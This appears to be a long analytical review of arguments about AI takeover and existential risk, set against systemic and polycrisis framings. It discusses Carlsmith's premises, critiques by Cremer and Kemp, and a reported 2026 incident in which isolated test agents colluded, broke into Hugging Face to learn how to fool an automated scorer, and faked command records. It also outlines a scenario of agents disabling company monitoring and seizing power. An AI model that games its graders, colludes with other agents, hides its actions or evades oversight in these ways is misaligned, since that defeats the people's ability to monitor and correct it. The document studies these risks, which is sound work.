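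A system with a strange goal is not necessarily dangerous, so the third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that people and powerful AI systems would have specific reasons for conflict, because they would compete for scarce resources and people plan to keep AI under control. If they are right, trying to control a misaligned system gives it a reason to resist.

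People normally fix faulty software by patching it or switching it off. A capable misaligned system could make this difficult by behaving well during tests, resisting shutdown or copying itself to other computers. Developers could avoid the problem by not building such systems, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a ban would need the whole world to agree, despite everyone's interest in the benefits of advanced AI.

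The last premise is that an AI takeover could be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe even if people survived. Human dictators grow old, and their officials fall out with one another. A system that could copy itself would not age, and if it controlled the world's weapons and industry, it could prevent any rival from emerging.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his own six premises for the period up to 2070.

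| Premise | Probability, if the premises above it are true |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
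| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone will die. They write that developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improve, without knowing what goals result. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. A trained AI might likewise do what its developers reward while it is weak, then pursue different goals once it has more options. It could kill people without hating them, by using up the energy and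 matter they need to live.

Much of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and this near-certainty comes from the third row of the table. Carlsmith thought alignment might well be manageable, while Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods have almost no chance of achieving it. The comparison with evolution only partly supports their view. It illustrates well how selection can produce unintended goals, but developers can test a model partway through training and retrain it, which has no equivalent in evolution.

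### Evidence from 2026

In a February 2026 review of evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems with the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability, and an environment that gives them the opportunity.

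The review found early signs of all this in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. But Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not cause loss of control, partly because agents reliably failed at longer tasks. They also reported that the length of the tasks that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

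The review's conclusion about longer tasks was soon out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave access to the agents' records to three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

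The trouble began because some tasks could not be completed as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which was the only way the instructions allowed. Agents that could not succeed that way looked for other methods. Within hours of finding one another, they could produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

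This is strong evidence for the second premise of the takeover argument. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. They also worked together on a scale that surprised the investigators. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing to learn something useful to the group. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, although the fakes investigators found were small tests.

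However, the agents were trying to pass an exam. Wijk and colleagues found that they tampered with records to deceive the automated scorer, not people, and that much of the activity died down as their runs ended. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had led to this behaviour. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

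OpenAI's slow response is some evidence for the fourth premise, that people may fail to correct such systems. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. But OpenAI was running the agents without the safeguards it uses for its public products, so the case does not show that the best available oversight would have failed.

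Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called the attack the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. Whether they were right depends on the definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI arguably did lose control for several days by that definition, but not by the narrower one in the review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, because it was able to regain control. Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that the three conditions had now come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did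 not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, was more alarmed. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. She expected that within another six months, agents would be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. In her scenario, the operation then disables the company's monitoring and draws in newer models, while the company hands over more and more of its work to AI systems. By the time governments and armies depend on these systems, the agents may be able to seize power outright.

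The agents in July had completed none of these steps, and Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky. Her 50% is a judgement about their tendencies, such as how far they cooperated and how ambitious their aims were, not about how much of the necessary power they had. Commenters asked how a takeover would happen. One listed possible means, from biological weapons to a robot coup, and thought most would not be available within six months. In Cotra's scenario, people hand over power themselves, which avoids this problem but gives them more chances to notice and stop.

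Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done. So a newer model can be worse aligned than an older one in ways that matter for control. But the tests caught the problem, and the company held the model back at some commercial cost. This counts against the claim that people cannot correct misaligned AI, at least while models that could pass safety tests by pretending to be aligned still fail them.

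### Doubts about the premises

Many sceptics have doubted that AI will become capable enough to take over. Brookings argued in July 2025 that progress had slowed and that superintelligence seemed remote. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That last claim is much weaker now, because AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. Sceptics can no longer use AI's present weakness as their main evidence, though progress may still stop short of what a takeover would require.

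A second doubt in the Brookings article is that AI systems are tools that do only what people tell them to do, though the article adds that people may specify a task badly. Bad specification is a weaker explanation for the Hugging Face attack, because the instructions ruled out what the agents did. The agents may still have been doing what they were trained to do, which was to get high scores. But if training can teach a system to disregard its instructions, calling it a tool doesn't make it safe.

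It is less clear that misaligned systems would seek power for themselves. One commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that they hid information and influenced the evaluator because doing so helped. This casts doubt on the word "rogue" more than on the danger, because instrumental convergence predicts that systems will do such things in pursuit of a goal. The agents did seek access to more computer systems as a means to an end. However, the theory is usually illustrated with a machine that protects itself in order to reach its goal, and some of these agents gave up their own goal to help others. Nobody yet knows whether systems with larger aims would behave more like that machine or more like these agents.

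Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect monitoring to detect and prevent dangerous behaviour. The Astra decision supports this expectation and the Hugging Face attack does not, but both concern systems much weaker than the argument requires. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that more powerful AI systems need more reliable safety mechanisms, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them. Even a small yearly failure rate would add up over the thousands of years they consider, but their reply is weaker over a few decades.

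There is also a doubt about the argument as a whole. A conclusion that needs five or six premises to be true might seem improbable even if each premise is plausible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turn this around by asking how humanity would survive. They see four main ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy us.
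- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

Humanity needs only one of these to work. If p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>4</sub> are their probabilities, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is

P = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)(1 − p<sub>4</sub>).

If each has an even chance, P is 1/16, or about 6%. To bring P down to 1%, each would need a probability of about 68%. The philosophers conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. Whether 68% is unreasonable is debatable, but the failures could easily have a common cause. A commercial race would make a ban less likely and leave less time for work on goals and monitoring. The later probabilities would then be lower than they look when people consider them one at a time.

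Carlsmith's method and this one use the same arithmetic, since each way of surviving is a way for one of the premises to be false. The main difference is that the second method requires people who expect us to survive to explain how. Every such explanation is also speculative, which makes it harder to dismiss the danger as speculative.

### Why extinction gets a category of its own

Even a 5% risk doesn't by itself justify treating AI apart from other crises, since many other dangers are more likely. The usual justification is Parfit's comparison, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), of peace with nuclear wars that kill 99% and 100% of the world's people. Counting only deaths, the 99% war is nearly as bad as extinction. With eight billion people alive, it would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million.

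Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors of the 99% war could have descendants and rebuild civilisation. Using Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives, going from 99% to 100% loses more than a million times as many lives as going from peace to 99%. On this view, a list that places extinction one line above a terrible war is badly misleading.

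The comparison assumes that the survivors rebuild. If they never could, the war that killed 99% of people would also be an existential catastrophe, and the gap between the outcomes would mostly disappear. The prospect of recovery is one reason misaligned AI worries people in this field more than nuclear war does. Survivors of a war can leave their shelters when it ends, but an AI that had taken over might hunt survivors down, or at least never let them regain power. In *The Precipice*, Ord roughly guessed that the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

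Someone who rejects Parfit's view can still think AI takeover is a huge danger. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. But they would measure extinction on the same scale as other disasters, so a more likely crisis that killed a billion people could outrank it. The stronger conclusion that extinction belongs in a category of its own depends on Parfit's comparison.

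### The dilution objection

Bostrom came close to making the dilution objection in 2013, when he wrote that altruism is too scarce to spread across many less effective projects, but he was writing about charity in general, not polycrisis. The full objection is a reconstruction from four claims that researchers have mostly made separately and for other purposes.

**There is no second attempt.** Societies usually learn from disasters, rewriting building codes after earthquakes and banking rules after crashes. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody can learn by trial and error from an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI, comparing superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can't repair once it is out of reach. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but they will have to succeed on the first try with a system strong enough to take over.

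The Hugging Face attack is a partial answer, because it was a serious failure that people survived and could learn from. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend using such accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. How much this helps depends on whether lessons from weak systems still apply to strong ones, and on whether there are more warnings. Cotra isn't sure there will be another warning as clear, since future agents could be better at hiding what they did.

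**An AI opponent adapts to defences.** A misaligned AI might study a country's defences and look for a way round them, whereas a drought does not respond to grain reserves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes a version of this claim when it asks whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. The agents in July did this on a small scale. They read a paper about the test, inferred what the scorer would check, and researched ways to defeat it, although they were wrong about how it worked.

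The further claim that general resilience may therefore not stop an AI takeover is a reconstruction of the argument. It is plausible for a system that can outthink its opponents in every field, but much less so for anything weaker. Human hackers also adapt, yet defenders still reduce the damage by isolating networks and keeping backups. Bengio and colleagues see a role for societal resilience, including stronger critical infrastructure, because other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. Resilience might also matter if a society weakened by other crises were easier to take over.

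**The work is technical and concerns a few developers.** This argument is also a reconstruction. Much of the work that could prevent misalignment consists of examining models' internals, testing models for deception and using AI systems to oversee one another. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few organisations can do it. Experts on food supply or public debt have little to contribute to this work, and a broad programme on the polycrisis could easily spend its money without changing what any of these developers does.

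This is a fair description of alignment research, but several of the people most worried about takeover don't think technical work will be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by treaty. Diplomacy and rivalry between great powers matter a great deal for a treaty, and polycrisis researchers study both. So this claim is weakest when combined with the most pessimistic version of the takeover argument.

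**Long lists of crises hide differences in severity.** This argument follows from Parfit's comparison, but applying it to polycrisis research is again a reconstruction. The Cascade Institute's list of 14 global stresses fits the complaint fairly well, since it gives existential risk from AI a single sentence. But lists are not always a problem. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed the best-known public statement about AI and extinction, which, as Brookings recounts, called for extinction from AI to get the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories presumably thought that listing AI with other grave dangers would make it look more serious. A short list of things that might kill everyone can have that effect, but it would probably be lost in a long list that also includes ageing populations.

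All four claims concern what would be lost if attention moved away from misalignment, but they do not show that the polycrisis framing moves it. Brookings argues the opposite, that with limited resources researchers should spend most of their time on harms more urgent than extinction. Both sides assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, which should be tested by experiment.

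### How a polycrisis analyst would read the Hugging Face attack

Polycrisis researchers do not appear to have published an analysis of the attack, but one could be based on the Cascade Institute's model of stresses and triggers. The stresses had been building for months: OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, its agents had been sending one another unauthorised messages in training since May, and it gave some agents enough computing power to keep working for days on tasks they could not solve. The trigger was the launch of tens of thousands of agents in early July. The failure then spread through a shared software store inside OpenAI, and from there to another company. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, so they had the same weaknesses, as banks might if they all relied on the same AI.

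On this reading, blaming the attack on rogue agents would be trigger fixation, like blaming a wildfire on a campfire. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour, rather than on the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made, risk building the company's defence for it. Their concern is legal responsibility rather than polycrisis, but they too look for causes in the organisation around the AI.

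In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI, by contrast, explains that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The UN panel accepts both accounts. It describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and training that leads agents to adopt their own goals as the more serious one.

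The two readings lead to different repairs, either of which might have been enough for the systems of 2026. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented this attack even with the agents' goals unchanged, and better goals would have prevented it even if the isolation had failed. Those who want misalignment treated apart are thinking about later systems, which may be able to defeat isolation and monitoring. People's safety would then depend only on those systems' goals.

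The attack stayed within information technology and its immediate consequences were limited, so it was not a polycrisis in the Cascade Institute's sense. Booth notes, however, that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The UN panel's summary of its findings, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, points out that a failure of this kind may not stay within one company or country, and that nobody sees enough incidents on their own to recognise every pattern. Aviation dealt with a similar problem by sharing accident reports. Sharing reports would help with misaligned AI under either framing, provided that the early accidents are small enough that people can still report them.

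## What do systemic-risk scholars say existential-risk research leaves out?

Several scholars of global catastrophic risk say their own field needs correcting. They argue that it has studied events that could kill everyone but neglected the weaknesses in society that could turn a smaller event into a catastrophe. They also question the values behind the field's definitions and ask who creates the dangers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge says that research on global catastrophic risk has made few connections to systemic risk, and that research on systemic risk rarely considers the worst outcomes.

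### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, adapt a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as those houses standing in an earthquake zone. The factors have no units, so nobody can calculate a risk this way, but the multiplication implies that reducing any one factor reduces the risk. Governments therefore have options besides removing the hazard.

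Liu and colleagues accept that existential-risk researchers have identified hazards that could each destroy humanity on their own. They argue that an existential catastrophe does not require such a hazard, because a much smaller shock could have the same result in a sufficiently vulnerable world. For example, farmers across the world grow the same few staple crops, so an engineered crop disease could do far more damage than it would if they grew a wider variety. They call these slower, more complex routes to disaster "boring apocalypses".

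Liu and colleagues give AI surveillance as an example. Governments could use it to find someone engineering a pandemic, which would reduce one existential risk, but a totalitarian regime could use the same tools to find its opponents. The tools might also reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, and a country that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to use them first. None of this requires superintelligence or misalignment. Liu and colleagues still think research on aligning superintelligence is necessary, but they worry that a government might pay for technical research, consider the problem solved and change nothing else.

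The paper also sorts vulnerabilities by origin. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission (having no defence against asteroids), negligence (growing identical crops everywhere) or intention (keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false). This sorting shows where laws could help, but it works poorly for AI. The paper lists misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, although misalignment is by definition unintended. Elsewhere it also treats AI as a form of exposure and as a hazard, so the classification gives little guidance on where to intervene.

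Liu and colleagues concede that a few hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. Their examples are the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in and a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable. They do not put superintelligence in this group, but people who think it would kill everyone within days probably would. Much of the dispute over the correction claim is about whether misaligned AI is more like the earthquake or the physics experiment.

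### Whose values define the danger?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider by far the most influential in the field. It combines three views. Transhumanism holds that there is value in turning humans into beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarianism holds that we should seek the greatest total wellbeing, which favours creating many happy people. Strong longtermism holds that some choices should be judged mainly by their effects on the distant future. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the combination is a fringe position, though they say this doesn't make it wrong.

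These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's original definition, extinction in a nuclear war is an existential catastrophe, but so is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology. Ord's definition avoids this by leaving humanity's potential unspecified. He suggests that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot know they are safe until they have decided which futures would count as a loss.

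Their objection is strong for dystopia and stagnation, where people disagree about what would be lost, but much weaker for extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. Someone with her view still has strong reason to fear an AI that kills everyone, and would reject only Parfit's reason for putting extinction in its own category.

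Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the ethics of extinction from the study of how likely it is. They also recommend asking how much a process would raise the probability of extinction, given the state of the world, instead of whether it "is" an existential risk. Climate change might then matter a great deal even if it could never kill everyone directly.

These scholars suspect that AI gets priority partly because so little evidence constrains stories about it. Detailed climate data rule out many scenarios, but nobody can yet rule out the ways an imagined machine might kill people. They warn that a field that looks for a single hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction".

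This criticism is weaker than it was. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were real systems, and investigators could read what the agents had written during the attack. The attack provided evidence about misaligned behaviour, but the steps from there to extinction are still conjecture. Cremer and Kemp are right that these steps deserve the same scrutiny as any other forecast.

They also criticise the use of expected value, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. By this method, even a tiny chance of saving a future that could contain enough happy people outweighs any ordinary good. The same reasoning would oblige someone to give his wallet to a stranger who claimed to be a wizard and promised a thousand quadrillion happy days in return, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. This problem damages arguments that rest on tiny probabilities, but the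 case for worrying about AI doesn't need them. Carlsmith estimated the probability of a takeover at about 5%, and people routinely insure against less likely disasters. Cremer and Kemp would answer that the estimate itself is doubtful, which is a different objection.

### Who decides which risks to take?

Cremer and Kemp's other main concern is that measures against extinction could themselves be dangerous. They discuss Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let small groups devastate civilisation. His proposed protection includes worldwide surveillance, possibly with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. An authoritarian government could easily misuse such a system. Leaders have often used emergencies to gain power. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments had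 more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate proposals for reducing extreme risks, and they want existential-risk research to recruit people with more varied beliefs and backgrounds. Billionaires provide much of the field's funding, and most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups make better judgements, citing theoretical work and computer simulations in which diverse groups of problem-solvers did better than uniform groups whose members were individually more accurate.

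The argument from diversity is more convincing for some questions than others. A citizens' assembly is well placed to decide how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits of AI, but it has no obvious advantage in working out what goals a model has learned in training. More democratic control wouldn't necessarily draw attention away from misalignment. Cremer and Kemp report that citizens are often more averse to risk than their governments, so an assembly might well demand more caution from AI developers than the experts do.

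They also complain that leading texts on existential risk treat technological progress as almost unstoppable, and so focus on safer ways to build dangerous technologies rather than on banning them. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. The criticism no longer applies to everyone who worries about misaligned AI, since Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

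### A framework with four parts

Researchers who want to combine the study of global catastrophic risk with the study of complex systems have since developed a four-part framework. They start by observing that many of the worst hazards come from within the global system, the worldwide network of economic, political and social relations on which most people depend.

A *hazard* is the immediate event or process that could lead to disaster. Asteroids occur naturally, but people build nuclear weapons and advanced AI because of rivalries and incentives that someone could study and perhaps change.

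*Amplification* occurs when the system makes the damage much larger than the hazard's direct impact. In March 2021, a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. People's reactions can also amplify a hazard. For example, when countries respond to high food prices by restricting exports, they usually raise prices further.

A system's *vulnerability* determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard would cause. The researchers think vulnerability is growing because the world is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. They illustrate the effect of connection with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade helps a country through a bad harvest but can also spread a failure around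 the world.

The researchers' picture of a ball in a valley is much like the Cascade Institute's, but their ball is the whole global system, and some neighbouring valleys are global catastrophes. Once a hazard pushes the ball over the ridge, feedbacks within society carry it down the other side, even if the hazard has passed. The world is more vulnerable if its present valley is shallow, if the slope beyond the ridge is steep, or if life in the next valley would be terrible.

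*Latent risk* stays dormant until conditions change. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very fast. Latent risk is also a reason to doubt Bostrom's point that civilisation would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse. Earlier generations have burned most of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, so survivors might be unable to industrialise again. The researchers acknowledge that any reasoning about a world after collapse is speculative.

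They also claim that developments in AI could escalate into catastrophe well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, for example by destabilising societies and economies or making biological and nuclear dangers worse. They cite other work in support, including Kasirzadeh's hypothesis about accumulating harms, but do not estimate how likely this is.

### Misaligned AI in the four-part framework

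The researchers mention AI only briefly, but all four parts can be applied to a misaligned system.

| Part of the framework | Possible application to misaligned AI |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Competing developers build capable systems before they can reliably control the systems' goals |
| Amplification | A misaligned system copies itself or spreads through software that many organisations share |
| Vulnerability | Hospitals, banks and power grids depend on the same few models and cloud companies |
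| Latent risk | A system behaves well until it has more power, while people lose the ability to manage without it |

The exercise draws attention to causes that a study of the model alone would miss. Researchers who examine a model's internals may discover that it has learned the wrong goal, but not why a company released it before they had finished looking. Competition could explain the early release, and also why hospitals and banks adopt the model so quickly, since they have rivals too. Competitive pressure would then increase both the hazard and the vulnerability, and a policy that reduced this pressure would help with both.

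The idea of latent risk also applies to switching AI off. If power grids and hospitals could no longer run without AI, a sudden shutdown might do great harm, just as suddenly stopping the spraying of particles to cool the planet might. Officials who suspected that a system was misaligned would then have a strong reason to wait for better evidence, which would give the system more time to take over. Keeping manual procedures and staff who know how to use them would make it easier to decide on a shutdown, and so help guard against takeover without changing how models are trained.

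The framework works less well for an AI that can plan around defences. Suppose a society has ten equally serious weaknesses and engineers repair nine of them. A shock that strikes one of the ten places at random is now only a tenth as likely to cause a disaster, while an opponent that can find the last weakness is as dangerous as before. More generally, let v<sub>i</sub> be the harm from a strike on weakness i, and p<sub>i</sub> the probability that a random shock strikes there. The expected harm from a random shock is

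Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>,

whereas an opponent that knows every weakness and can reach it will cause the largest v<sub>i</sub>.

A planning system can choose which vulnerabilities to exploit, so hazard and vulnerability are no longer separate factors. It could also create new vulnerabilities, for instance by persuading people to rely on it more. If people strengthened their defenses, it could keep trying in a different way.

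How much this weakens the framework depends on the AI's abilities. The July agents were far from knowing every weakness, and against systems like them, each repair removes an opportunity and gives people more time to notice an attack. Partial repairs might achieve almost nothing against a system that could find and exploit every weakness.

### Do a few organisations create the danger?

The four-part framework leaves open who is responsible for the hazards. Luke Kemp, Cremer's co-author, blames a small number of powerful organisations, which he calls "agents of doom". In an interview about his analysis of 5,000 years of civilisation, Kemp said that human nature was not the problem (Carrington, 2025, *Give Us Equality or Give Us Death?*). Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* quotes him as saying that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from "secretive,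 highly wealthy, powerful groups", such as big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry.

The evidence supports his point about concentration. Nine states have nuclear weapons, 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of carbon dioxide emissions to date, and a handful of companies lead AI development.

The four-part framework accepts these facts but gives more weight to incentives. Companies sell fossil fuels because it is very profitable, and governments keep nuclear weapons because they think their rivals leave them no choice. National and international institutions have failed to change these incentives. On this view, replacing the managers of one AI company would achieve little, because the next managers would face the same competitors and investors.

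These explanations are compatible, and each has a weakness on its own. If incentives decided everything, OpenAI would hardly have held back GPT-6.1 Astra at some commercial cost, so the people in charge have some freedom. But a danger isn't easy to control just because few actors are involved. The nine nuclear states have not given up their weapons, even though everyone has known for decades who they are.

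Kemp's argument also makes the two framings harder to separate. People who want misalignment treated as a separate problem argue that a few developers matter far more than everyone else, and Kemp agrees. The main difference is that alignment researchers want to give those developers better methods, while Kemp wants the public to have power over them.

### Replies from existential-risk researchers

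Existential-risk researchers can reply that people find specific remedies by starting with a hazard. They have some support from the disaster specialists whose methods the critics recommend. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note from the UN's disaster-reduction office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of 302 known hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. The resulting list of ten includes pandemics, nuclear weapons and international armed conflict. Stauffer and colleagues also look for vulnerabilities, but they say it is important to start with hazards because analysts need to know a hazard to identify the vulnerabilities that go with it.

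This is a good argument in the case of misaligned AI. A system might behave well only while it believes that someone is testing it, and researchers who know this can develop tests for deception. A general programme to make society more resilient would be unlikely to produce such tests.

The same note also shows the danger of relying on a list of hazards. AI was not among the 302, and the note covers it only because respondents pointed out that it was missing. The survey also measured agreement, not severity or probability. International armed conflict scored 100% because all 26 people who gave an opinion thought it could escalate, while flash floods scored 49% because 38 people said yes and 39 said no. The final ten include harmful algal blooms, which few people would consider as serious as nuclear war. Stauffer and colleagues eventually treated AI both as a process that could worsen many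 other hazards and as an existential risk in itself.

A second reply is that the field already studies vulnerability, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, an online summary of his argument, lists states' limited ability to prevent small groups from doing harm as one such weakness. It puts his threshold for the devastation of civilisation at the death of 15% of the world's people or a comparable economic collapse, which is far short of extinction. According to Cremer and Kemp, one of his scenarios involves many individuals who each do minor damage that adds up to a global catastrophe. So it is unfair to say that the field considers only single abrupt events. But Bostrom is mostly concerned with society's inability to stop people from using dangerous inventions, and says much less about fragile food supplies or shared software.

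Some work has also addressed responsibility. *Who shapes global risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes attempts from 2018 to catalogue the individuals and groups that might destroy the world on purpose or by accident. Like Kemp, it notes that the power to influence such events usually lies with very few groups.

Ord's framework answers part of the remaining criticism, because it includes existential risk factors, which raise existential risk without being catastrophes themselves. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge this but object that he gives priority to direct risks, and that nobody understands society well enough to separate direct from indirect causes. They are right to object to that priority. If a crisis raised the probability of an AI takeover from 5% to 6%, preventing that crisis would be worth ten times as much as eliminating a direct risk of 1 in 1,000, if both efforts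 cost the same. Their objection about separating causes is weaker, because their own proposal faces the same difficulty. Anyone who asks how much climate change raises the probability of extinction also has to trace indirect effects through a complicated world.

The strongest criticism is that researchers who begin with a finished superintelligence explain too little about why developers would build it before it was safe, or why people would depend on it so heavily that they could not switch it off. The claim that reducing society's vulnerability would reduce the danger from AI holds only for systems that people still have some chance of stopping. But systemic-risk scholars have written a great deal about climate change and very little about advanced AI. The researchers behind the four-part framework also concede that thinking in terms of risk, rather than crises already under way, makes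 it easier to speak clearly about the worst outcomes.

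## Can many smaller AI harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Many smaller AI harms could plausibly weaken societies until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. It is much less clear that the collapse would be permanent, and a collapse from which people recover is not an existential catastrophe. Much of the debate starts from Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative routes to disaster.

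### The two pathways

Under Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI abruptly ruins humanity's future, which matches Ord's idea of a catastrophe as a single decisive event. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh compares the second route to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total may do irreversible damage. Ord had already contrasted nuclear weapons, which could cause a sudden catastrophe, with climate change, which results from small choices by everyone, and Kasirzadeh applied this contrast to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same two labels to sort systemic risks from AI and lists mass unemployment and the concentration of power among the accumulative ones.

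To describe how a small harm becomes a large one, Kasirzadeh borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another:

1. **Perturbation.** A disturbance starts the process, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. **Spread.** The disturbance travels to connected systems, as when one trading error sets off automated responses across a market.
3. **Amplification.** The effects grow. Other AI systems may build on the flawed output and enlarge the error, or the disturbance may go round a loop and come back stronger each time.
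4. **Transition.** Beyond some threshold, a small further change tips the whole system into a different state, as glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

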